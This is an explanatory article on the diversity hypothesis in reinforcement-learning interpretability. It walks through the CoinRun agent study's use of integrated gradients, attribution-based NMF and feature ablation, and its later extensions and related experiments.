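# The diversity hypothesis: does varied training make the features of game-playing agents interpretable?

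## What are CoinRun and the agent that was studied?

The diversity hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that people can make sense of what a neural network has learned when, and mostly only when, its training was varied enough. It comes from a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, and colleagues, who trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game divided into stages called levels, and then examined what the networks had learned. In a network trained on an endless supply of different levels, they found parts that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and that mostly pushed the network's output in the direction one would expect. The researchers could make little sense of the inside of a network trained on only 100 levels, even though it played those levels almost perfectly.

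The researchers who proposed the hypothesis called it "highly unproven." Judging it requires knowing what varies in CoinRun, what stays the same, and what was available to the network.

### The game

CoinRun is a platform game like *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but much simpler. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well game-playing programs cope with levels they have not met before. The player's character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of which kill the character. Boxes are harmless, and the character can move past them or land on them. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps, where a timestep is one picture and one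 action. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps, depending on the level.

The agent receives a fixed reward for reaching the coin and no reward for getting partway or dying. This makes scores easy to interpret, since the average reward is the share of levels completed times that fixed reward.

The player has nine actions, but three of them do nothing and are left over from other games that shared the same controls. Pressing up prepares a jump, and the character leaves the ground on the next action that is not up. Left and right have a weaker effect in mid-air.

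A still picture does not show which way the character is moving, and the agent needs that information to time a landing. Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares into the top left corner of every picture. The shade of the left square gives the horizontal speed, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right). The right square does the same for vertical speed, with black for falling and white for rising. Giving the network several successive pictures would also have worked, but it learned fastest with the painted squares. The squares are ordinary pixels, so the network has to learn what they mean, just as it has to learn to recognise a coin.

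A program builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, using a technique called procedural generation. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal chances, and the difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear.

The layout is new in each level, but much else stays the same. Every level uses the same handful of small pictures, or sprites, for its objects, with a few alternatives for the enemies and the character's colour. The rules of motion never change, and the coin is always at the right-hand end. The hypothesis depends heavily on this contrast between varied layouts and largely uniform appearance and behaviour.

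CoinRun has two versions, and the 2020 study used the original. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced a revised version as part of Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. The revised version is significantly harder because it leaves out the painted velocity squares, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

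### How an agent learns to play

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, here the game, and a training procedure adjusts it so that it collects more reward. Two quantities do most of the work, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the standard definitions of both. The policy is the rule for choosing actions. For CoinRun it is a set of nine probabilities, recomputed at every timestep, from which the agent draws its next move. The value function is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come:

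$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at timestep $t$, the $r$'s are the rewards from then on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways play might go under the current policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In CoinRun this sum has at most one nonzero term, because only the coin gives a reward. Suppose that reward is 1. Hilton's team used $\gamma = 0.999$, so a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 50 timesteps gives a value of about 0.95, and one 500 timesteps away gives about 0.61. If the agent has an even chance of dying on the way, the value halves. The value function thus amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take.

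A network might make an estimate like that by detecting the buzzsaws and the coin on the screen. It might also do so by matching the screen to a memorized level and the number of timesteps left in it. Both methods give the right number on a familiar level.

The agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In PPO, the agent plays for a while with its current policy, then the procedure updates the network several times on the record of that play, and the cycle repeats. For each action in the record, PPO computes an advantage, $A_t$, which is how much better things went after the action than the value function had predicted. The updates make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

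Reusing the same record many times can wreck a policy by pushing it too far, so PPO limits the push. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action divided by its old probability. The quantity that PPO maximizes, averaged over the record, is

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho_t$ off at the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Say the agent jumped in front of a buzzsaw, an action to which its policy had given a probability of 30%, and the jump went better than predicted. Raising that probability improves the objective until it reaches 36%, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this record.

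The network receives only pixels and an occasional reward, with no labels for objects such as buzzsaws. If it develops a buzzsaw detector, it does so because detecting buzzsaws helped it predict the reward or choose actions.

### The network

The agent's network receives a single colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, and passes it through a series of layers. The early layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, which acts as a detector, across the picture and computes one number at each position. The map of numbers from one detector is called a channel, and each number is an activation. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the output of such a layer as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and the third for the channel. If one channel responds to buzzsaws,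 its activations are high where there is a buzzsaw on the screen and near zero elsewhere.

| Layer | Type | Channels or units | Pooling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | convolutional, 7×7 | 16 | yes |
| 2a | convolutional, 5×5 | 32 | no |
| 2b | convolutional, 5×5 | 32 | yes |
| 3a | convolutional, 5×5 | 32 | yes |
| 4a | convolutional, 5×5 | 32 | yes |
| first dense | dense | 256 | no |
| second dense | dense | 512 | no |
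| output | dense | 10 | no |

Pooling merges each two-by-two block of positions into one, which halves the width and height of the map. By layer 2b the grid is roughly 32 by 32 positions, with 32 activations at each. Each unit in a dense layer uses all the outputs of the previous layer, so its activation no longer corresponds to a particular place on the screen. One of the ten final numbers is the value function, and the other nine determine the policy. Both use all the layers before the last one.

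Hilton's team made this design by simplifying IMPALA, a larger network commonly used for such games, partly to make the network easier to interpret.

The network has no memory, so it chooses each action using only the current image. This explains some of the agent's rare mistakes. In one case, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the character was in the air. By the time the buzzsaw came back into view, the character had drifted too far to avoid it.

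The agent trained for about 2 billion timesteps. The researchers kept the usual PPO settings for CoinRun but ran four times as many copies of the game in parallel, which the smaller network seemed to need to reach the same performance. A game lasts about 100 timesteps on average, according to OpenAI's page on CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, so the agent played roughly 20 million levels, nearly all of them different. By the end of training, it failed about 1 level in 200.

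### Features, memorization and the generalization gap

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things it can refer to, including single neurons, directions in activation space, and components of larger circuits. For the CoinRun agent, the useful definition is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. Layer 2b has 32 activations at each position, one per channel, which form a list $a$. A direction is another list of 32 numbers, $v$, and the dot product $v \cdot a$ measures how strongly the feature is present at that position. The simplest kind of direction picks out a single channel.

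*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it goes with, as well as readable from the activations. It also cautions that a direction that tracks a concept may be only one of several ways the network represents it, so the network may represent buzzsaws in other ways besides a buzzsaw direction in layer 2b.

A feature is interpretable if a person can state its meaning and its effect on the output makes sense. For example, a feature that responds to buzzsaws and lowers the value function is interpretable. A feature that responds reliably to a certain piece of background scenery and raises the value function is easy to describe but not interpretable, because scenery doesn't affect whether the character survives.

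Such features can still be useful to a network trained repeatedly on the same levels. The training distribution is the range of situations a network encounters in training and how often each occurs. In CoinRun, an experimenter can narrow it by fixing the number of levels, using a setting in the code that Cobbe and colleagues released. In their experiments, agents trained for 256 million timesteps, or about 2.5 million games of average length. With a set of 100 levels, that is about 25,000 plays of each level.

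Under those conditions an agent can overfit, which OpenAI describes as latching onto the specifics of the environment instead of learning skills that carry over. The clearest case is memorization, where the network solves its training levels using features that are specific to them and don't help on new ones. A network with no memory between timesteps can still memorize levels, because training over millions of games stores the information in its weights. For example, if an arrangement of blocks occurs in only one of the 100 levels, 60 timesteps before the coin, a detector for that arrangement is enough to produce a good value estimate and a good action.

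Overfitting does not show in the training score, so researchers compare that score with one from unseen levels. The difference is the generalization gap, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

where $R$ is the average reward. Because every CoinRun level offers the same single reward, the gap translates directly into completion rates. One of the networks that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels finished 99% of those and 67% of new ones, a gap of about 33 percentage points after rounding.

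A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is skilled. An agent that presses buttons at random does about equally badly on old and new levels, so its gap is close to zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score.

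## How did the researchers find features inside the agent?

Hilton's team found their features in layer 2b, which produces about 33,000 activations for one screen. The team calculated how much each activation contributed to the value function, compressed the results into a few directions, and looked at pictures from the game to see what each direction responded to. As a check, they deleted two of the directions from the network and counted how often the agent died.

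### Dividing the value among the activations

Layer 2b splits the network into two parts. The lower part turns a screen $x$ into activations $A(x)$, and the upper part, $F$, computes the value function from those activations, so $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Attribution divides the output of $F$ among the activations. The researchers describe an activation with positive attribution as "good news" because it raised the agent's estimate of its chances, and one with negative attribution as "bad news" because it lowered that estimate.

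Attributing an output to a hidden layer lets researchers test whether a buzzsaw detected at a certain place affected the output. Researchers often attribute outputs to the pixels of the picture instead. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that pixels are a poor unit for this, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours and changes with things like brightness.

The simplest calculation multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. This works when $F$ is a straight line but can fail when it bends. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though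 the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. For activation number $i$ in layer 2b, with $a = A(x)$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way covered. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the entire output.

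The attributions always add up to the change in the output. By the chain rule, when $\alpha$ increases a little, $F(\alpha a)$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha a) = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives $F(a) - F(0)$, which equals $V(x) - F(0)$. The attributions to each channel at each position therefore add up to the full difference between the value $V(x)$ and the baseline $F(0)$.

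If $F(a) = a_1 a_2$, the gradient at $(1, 2)$ is $(2, 1)$, so multiplying gradient by activation attributes 2 to each activation. These attributions add up to 4, but the output is 2. On the path from zero, the gradient at $\alpha(1, 2)$ is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, which averages to $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$. Integrated gradients therefore attribute 1 to each activation, which adds up to the output of 2.

Computers cannot evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so Hilton's team evaluated it at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. This makes the sum approximate. The average of those ten fractions is 0.55 instead of 0.5, so in the example each activation would get 1.1 and the total would be 10% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that 20 to 300 evaluations are usual.

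The researchers also had to choose where the path starts. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended starting from a black image. In layer 2b, where a ReLU keeps all activations at zero or above, starting from zero means that no detector is responding. Hilton's team found that $F(0)$, the value function's output at that starting point, was of the same order as its average output, so the attributions roughly explain why the agent rates a screen better or worse than usual.

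### Compressing the attributions into a few directions

Each screen now has as many attributions as activations. To find patterns in the attributions, the team took a few thousand screens from the agent's play, spaced well apart, and put their attributions in a table with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each channel. With 3,000 screens of roughly 1,000 positions each, the table has about 3 million rows and 32 columns. It doesn't record which positions are neighbours.

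Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates such a table, $M$, as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries, $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a mixture of channels. Each row of $W$ lists the amount of each direction at one position on one screen. The researcher chooses the number of directions, and the algorithm adjusts $W$ and $H$ to make the approximation error small.

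Attributions can be negative, and NMF cannot handle negative numbers. The team therefore split the table into its positive part and its negative part, removed the minus signs from the latter, and stacked the two on top of each other. Here is an invented table with three channels, in percentage points of the value function:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw just ahead | −4 | −2 | 0 |
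| Buzzsaw further off | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw already passed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 3 |

After splitting and stacking, and leaving out rows that contain only zeros, the two positive rows come first and the two formerly negative rows follow. Two directions are enough to reproduce the result exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&3\\4&2&0\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\\2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

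The direction $(2, 1, 0)$ covers all three buzzsaws, whether they were a good sign or a bad one, and $(0, 0, 1)$ covers the coin. If the team had put the two parts side by side instead, every channel would have had one column for good signs and another for bad ones, and buzzsaws could have been split between two directions.

In the real agent, each direction was nearly "one-hot", consisting almost entirely of a single channel. So NMF mostly picked out which of the 32 channels were worth looking at.

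The team also applied NMF to the activations themselves, but the features were less relevant because NMF mainly reproduces the largest numbers in its table. Suppose one channel often reaches an activation of 10 in response to scenery, but each unit of activation changes the value by only 0.001. Another channel reaches 1 in response to buzzsaws, and each unit lowers the value by 0.05. The scenery channel's entry is ten times as large in a table of activations. In a table of attributions the entries are 0.01 and −0.05, so the buzzsaw channel's entry is five times as large in magnitude.

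The results in layer 2b fit this account. Many of the 16 directions the team got from activations corresponded to the ends of platforms, the sides of walls and the corners of boxes. With only four directions from attributions, the team found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of enemies moving right and the agent itself.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had suggested factorizing attributions into groups to explain what caused a network's current behaviour. But it calculated new groups for every image and warned against reusing them on other images. Hilton's team calculated one set of groups for the whole sample, so they could follow the same feature through an entire game.

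Researchers still use both methods, now on language models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applied a version of NMF that permits some negative numbers to models including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The resulting features steered the models' output better than those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. OpenAI's Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) combined attribution with sparse autoencoders to trace the sources of unwanted answers in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

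### Naming each direction

Each direction is a list of 32 numbers, and the researchers used dataset examples to work out what it responds to. They ran a few thousand screens through the network, found the places where a direction was most active, and cut out the patch of screen at each one. To keep the patches varied, they limited how many could come from the same position. A person then looked at the patches and wrote a label. The researchers used this method because a common alternative, generating an artificial image that excites a feature as strongly as possible, produced little more than clouds of colour for this network.

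Some labels were clear, such as "coin" or "left edge of box", but others were unclear, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen" and "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". A few patches that show little of their surroundings can also give a misleading impression of what a direction responds to elsewhere.

CoinRun increases this risk because some things, such as the velocity squares, always appear in the same part of the picture. A channel can therefore represent one thing in one part of the picture and an unrelated thing in another, and the later layers can tell them apart by position.

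To catch such cases, the team repeated the search for each position separately and arranged the patches that produced the strongest response in the shape of the screen. For the coin direction, the left half of this composite picture was almost empty because coins never appear there. But the top left contained white squares, because the "coin" feature also responded strongly to the velocity square for running right at full speed, which wasn't visible in the patches used to name the feature.

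### Following the features through a game

The researchers gave each feature a colour and laid its attributions over the screen, with positive and negative attributions in separate pictures. They could then step through a game and watch the value function, the agent's action probabilities and the features change together.

On any one screen, most of the attribution came from a small part of the layer. In one example with four features, the top ten of about 4,000 combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The team suspected that the network recognised objects from small arrangements of pixels, so that a single spot was enough to identify a buzzsaw. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative.

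The interface also helped explain several of the agent's rare deaths. In one game, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In another, the agent was in mid-air when the platform it was about to land on dropped off the bottom of the screen, and the agent stopped short. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they show that the interface can help explain a death, but not how often it does.

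To find errors in the value function itself, the team searched for timesteps with an extreme advantage, where either something surprising had happened or the prediction was off. A couple of these cases turned out to be what the team called hallucinations, where a feature responded to something that was not there:

- The value jumped from 95% to 98% for one timestep. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the coin feature responded to it.
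- The value fell from 94% to 85% for one timestep. The character, in grey-blue, was crouching in front of a mottled background, and the buzzsaw feature responded to it. There was a real buzzsaw on the screen as well, but most of the fall came from the character.

Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's play, but they are evidence for the labels. If a feature stands for coins in the network's calculations, it should raise the value even when it responds to the wrong thing. There would be no reason to expect this if the label only described the patches.

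Attribution became harder to read at these moments. In the buzzsaw case, most features had a lot of both positive and negative attribution, and the team had no good explanation for this. When the network produced extreme values, a substantial share of the attribution often lay outside the directions that NMF had found. The interface displayed this remainder as a separate "residual" feature.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

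Attribution is a calculation about the network, and a calculation can be wrong about what the agent would do. Hilton's team therefore edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen direction. If $v$ is the direction, written as a column of 32 numbers, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes it from any list of activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In the invented example, $v = (2, 1, 0)$ was the buzzsaw direction. Suppose that one position has activations $(4, 2, 3)$, so both the buzzsaw and the coin directions are active. Multiplying by $P$ gives $(0, 0, 3)$: the buzzsaw is gone and the coin remains.

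The team built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, 3a, so the edited network kept the same structure and needed no extra step while playing. Because the real directions were nearly one-hot, the edit in effect disconnected one channel of layer 2b from everything after it.

They made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and tested each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

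| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited: buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited: enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deaths from buzzsaws rose 34-fold after the first edit, and deaths from other causes did not rise. The second edit raised deaths from left-moving enemies 29-fold and had no effect on deaths from buzzsaws. It also raised the number of levels in which right-moving enemies killed the agent, from 12 to 97. The researchers pointed out that enemies change direction, so an enemy that the agent failed to notice moving left could hit the agent after turning around.

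The removal test is the strongest evidence that the labels are right, though it covered only two features. The team had found the directions by attributing the value function, but removing them also changed the agent's actions, so the policy relied on them too. If "buzzsaw" had only described some patches, disconnecting that channel would probably have harmed the agent's play in general or not at all.

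The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The original agent died from them in 0.37% of levels, the edited agent in 12.76%, and an agent that receives no visual information about buzzsaws in 32.20%. Measured by the increase in deaths over the original agent, the edit achieved about 39% of the effect of full blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50%, but the researchers could not get further without damaging the agent's other abilities.

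The edited agent must therefore have been detecting buzzsaws in some other way. The team designed the network without connections that let information bypass a layer, so everything that reaches the output passes through layer 2b. The remaining information about buzzsaws was therefore in that layer, in directions other than the one labelled "buzzsaw". One possible source is the direction in the activation-based list that responded to "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", but the team did not trace where the information came from.

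### What the method can miss

The buzzsaw result shows that NMF can find a feature's main direction but miss others that matter. Every screen has equal weight, so a few directions can reproduce most of the table while omitting a feature that appears on one screen in a thousand, even if the agent's survival depends on that feature. NMF also cannot express some features at all because it does not allow negative numbers. If the network represented speed as channel 5 minus channel 9, for example, no direction in $H$ could express it.

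The team chose to explain the value function, and this choice affects which features stand out. A detail that determines whether to jump now or one timestep later may barely change a competent agent's chances of finishing, so a feature that detects it would have little attribution to the value function and perhaps a lot to the policy. The same calculation works for the policy, but the team used the value function to find the features in layer 2b.

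Dividing credit among activations that work together also involves a convention. In the example $F(a) = a_1 a_2$, suppose that $a_1$ rises to 1 while $a_2$ is still zero, and then $a_2$ rises to 2. The product changes only in the second step, so $a_2$ gets all the credit. These attributions also add up to 2, and there is nothing in the function itself that makes the even split more correct. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path because it alone always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play the same role. They concede that the choice between their method and others that average over several paths is "somewhat subjective".

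*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes attribution as reliable between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. It expresses less certainty about layers further apart, but reports that the choice of path did not dominate the results in practice. The value function is five layers from layer 2b.

Other researchers have found weaknesses in gradient methods that may also apply here. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, show that fixed baselines, such as a constant or blurred image, introduce assumptions about colour and texture that do not match the network's behaviour. A baseline of zero in a hidden layer avoids the colour problem, but probably no CoinRun screen produces a layer full of zeros. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that small changes to the input can change these attributions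 substantially while barely changing the output. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where two pieces meet.

The network's design also helped the method. The team simplified a network called IMPALA, cutting its convolutional layers from 12 to five, and the researchers thought this reduction had improved interpretability the most. It concentrated the features for objects in layer 2b. In a deeper network, the same features would have been spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones, so searching any single layer would have revealed less.

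### Hilton's later method

Integrated gradients also depend on the axes used to describe the activations, which in layer 2b are the channels. For $F(a) = a_1 a_2$ at $(1, 2)$, the attributions were 1 and 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees and use $u = (a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w = (a_2 - a_1)/\sqrt{2}$, the same function becomes $(u^2 - w^2)/2$, and its attributions at the same point are 2.25 for $u$ and −0.25 for $w$. They still add up to 2, but one is now negative, which would be read as bad news.

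*Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (2026), which works with brain scans, notes that rotating the attributions for the old axes does not give the attributions for the new ones. The study avoids this problem by adding up the attribution over a group of directions. The total is the same whichever perpendicular axes one uses within the group.

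The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which is some reason to prefer the channels as axes. But a network may well represent something as a mixture of channels, and a method that starts from individual channels is not well suited to finding it. In 2024, Hilton wrote a note on a version of attribution that does not depend on the axes. Lintunen and Machado (2026) described the method in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* and used it to examine their own game-playing agent.

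They compare it to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Hilton's method weights that variation by how strongly the output responds to it. It uses two matrices. $\Sigma$ describes how the data $x$ vary around their average, and $\Gamma$ is the average of $g g^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output at each data point. The method looks for a projection $P$ that keeps at most $k$ directions and makes this quantity as small as possible:

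$$\mathrm{Tr}\left((I - P)\, \Sigma\, (I - P)^\top\, \Gamma\right)$$

Here $I - P$ extracts what the projection discards. The whole expression estimates the average squared change in the output from discarding it, assuming that the output responds roughly linearly and that the gradients vary independently of the data.

In the earlier example, the scenery channel varied by about 10 units with a gradient of 0.001, and the buzzsaw channel varied by about 1 unit with a gradient of −0.05. Dropping the scenery channel gives an error of $10^2 \times 0.001^2 = 0.0001$, and dropping the buzzsaw channel gives an error of $1^2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0025$. If only one can stay, Hilton's method keeps the buzzsaw channel. PCA uses only the squared variation, 100 against 1, so it keeps the scenery channel.

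Measuring a channel in units half as large doubles its values and halves its gradient, so their product stays the same. The same cancellation happens for any rotation or stretching of the axes, so the method still finds the same directions. PCA doesn't have this property, because it gives more weight to variation along an axis when that axis is stretched.

The new method needs no baseline or path and permits negative weights, but it loses much of the information that the CoinRun interface provided. It produces one set of directions for a whole collection of data, so it does not divide the value of a particular screen among the objects on it. It squares the gradients, which removes the distinction between what raises the value and what lowers it. It also uses gradients only at the data points, so the problem of the flat function returns if the output has levelled off at all of them. Finally,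 it finds a group of directions but does not determine which axes within the group are meaningful, so somebody still has to interpret them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) takes a related approach to this last problem. It looks for axes in a hidden layer that make the features easier to interpret, then uses integrated gradients to measure how the features affect one another.

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns features that change slowly as it plays and uses them as goals for practising skills. They applied Hilton's method, which turns each direction into a map of the screen, to the pixels of stored screens. They looked at *Freeway*, a road-crossing game in which the agent can move only up or down. One training task steered the agent towards things under its control by requiring the network to work out which action it had taken between two screens. The slowest-changing feature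 tracked the two slowest cars without this task, but appeared to track the agent's own height on the screen with it.

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of locked rooms and traps, Lintunen and Machado combined all the features in one calculation and ran it separately for each room. The maps highlighted keys, doors, skulls and laser gates, along with parts of the score display. Lintunen and Machado matched the maps to these objects by eye. Hilton's team had done the same with patches in CoinRun, then tested two of their labels by editing the network.

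## What exactly does the diversity hypothesis claim?

Hilton's team examined all five convolutional layers of the CoinRun agent and found interpretable features mainly in the third, layer 2b. That layer locates objects, and CoinRun randomizes the placement of objects from one game level to the next. The team suspected a connection and proposed that interpretable features "tend to arise (at a given level of abstraction) if and only ..." at that same level of abstraction.

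The word "tend" means that a single exception would not refute the hypothesis. The qualification about abstraction makes it more specific than a claim that variety helps. For example, it implies that a game with thousands of layouts but only one set of sprites should produce an agent with readable features for objects and unreadable ones for colour patterns.

### What the researchers saw in each layer

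| Part of the network | What it would represent | How much this varies in CoinRun | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers before 2b | Colour patterns | Little: a handful of visual patterns | Mostly memorized colour configurations |
| Layer 2b | Objects and their positions | A lot: a new layout in every level | Features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies |
| Layers after 2b | Relations between objects, and how they move | Little: a few simple rules | Mixtures of combinations of objects, hard to decipher |

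This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one network playing one game, and the team formulated the hypothesis after seeing it.

Depth could also explain the difference. An activation in layer 2b depends on a patch of screen 24 pixels wide, given the convolutions and pooling below it. The patch is 42 pixels wide in layer 3a and 78 in layer 4a, wider than the whole 64-pixel screen. The researchers labelled features by looking at patches cut from the screen, which works much better for a feature that detects one object than for one that depends on the entire scene. The higher layers might have looked just as muddled even if CoinRun had varied its rules of motion. To test this, one could train agents on a game with varied rules and a few fixed layouts, and see whether the readable features appear in a higher layer.

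### The two directions

The "only if" direction means that without diversity, interpretable features will be rare. The team argued that people can make sense of a feature only if it is general enough, such as one that detects buzzsaws wherever they appear. Training on a narrow distribution doesn't favor general features, because specific ones earn just as much reward. When the team trained an agent on 100 levels, its value function rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that it had memorized the number of timesteps to the end. The features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects.

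Even without an incentive to do so, a network might learn a general buzzsaw detector from 100 levels, perhaps because one detector uses less capacity than memorizing each buzzsaw separately.

Hilton's team did not expect the "if" direction to hold strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. If CoinRun drew different clouds in every level, the clouds would be diverse, but the agent could ignore them, so there would be no reason to expect a cloud detector. The team did expect diversity to be enough very often in practice. They thought generalization was "bottlenecked by diversity", meaning that the usual obstacle to a network learning general features is a lack of variety.

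### The chain through generalization

Both arguments run through generalization:

$$\text{diversity} \rightarrow \text{generalization} \rightarrow \text{interpretable features}$$

For the full "if and only if", each link has to hold in both directions, which makes four claims. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Diversity produces generalization | Agents trained on more varied levels do better on unseen ones |
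| Generalization requires diversity | Agents trained on few levels fail on unseen ones, even with other aids against overfitting |
| Generalization produces interpretable features | Agents that do well on unseen levels have readable features, whatever made them generalize |
| Interpretable features require generalization | Agents that fail on unseen levels lack readable features |

Hilton's team varied the number of training levels and measured both generalization and interpretability. If both rise with the number of levels, more levels may improve generalization, which in turn makes the features interpretable, or they may improve each separately. A sharper test would keep the same 100 levels and improve generalization another way, such as by regularization (adding penalties or noise that discourage overfitting). If better generalization does make features interpretable, they should become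 easier to interpret in this test too.

The last claim in the table is partly true by definition. The team rated features by whether each one focused consistently on the same objects and had an effect on the value function that made sense. Background objects were not supposed to matter. A feature that detects a landmark in one memorized level would therefore get a poor rating, and it also wouldn't help on unseen levels.

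### What counts as diverse?

In the main CoinRun experiments, diversity meant the number of training levels. But a program could generate 100,000 levels that differ only in the position of one box. It could also generate 1,000 levels that include every hazard in the game but always place buzzsaws and boxes side by side. The smaller set has more range, but an agent could do well in it by detecting boxes, without ever learning to recognise a buzzsaw.

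In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied several kinds of diversity separately. They trained small language models on sequences of arbitrary symbols. The first three symbols in each sequence followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model had to complete the next group with the same pattern. For example, "sun sea" continues with "sea" after "cat dog dog" and with "sun" after "cat dog cat".

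A model can solve this with an abstract feature for the role a symbol plays, A or B, regardless of which symbol it is. To test for such a feature, Li and Webb replaced the part of the activations that encoded one pattern with the part that encoded the other. They then measured the flip rate, which is how often the model's answer switched to fit the new pattern.

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
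|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | about 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Number of different symbols | 0% (50 symbols) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of patterns, with 100 symbols | 5% (2 patterns) | 95% (10 patterns) |
| Share of symbols that always played the same role | about 0% (all of them) | 98% (none of them) |

Models trained on 200 examples did not generalize at all, so their low flip rate fits the chain. The last row fits less well. When every symbol always played the same role in training, the models still got nearly all new sequences of that kind right, even though they lacked the abstract feature. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, they failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles. Whether those models "generalized" depends on which unseen cases one counts.

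The flip rate tests for one feature that Li and Webb defined beforehand. A model that instead learned "this symbol is always an A" would score zero, but a person might find its features just as easy to understand. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when abstract features arise than about when interpretable ones do.

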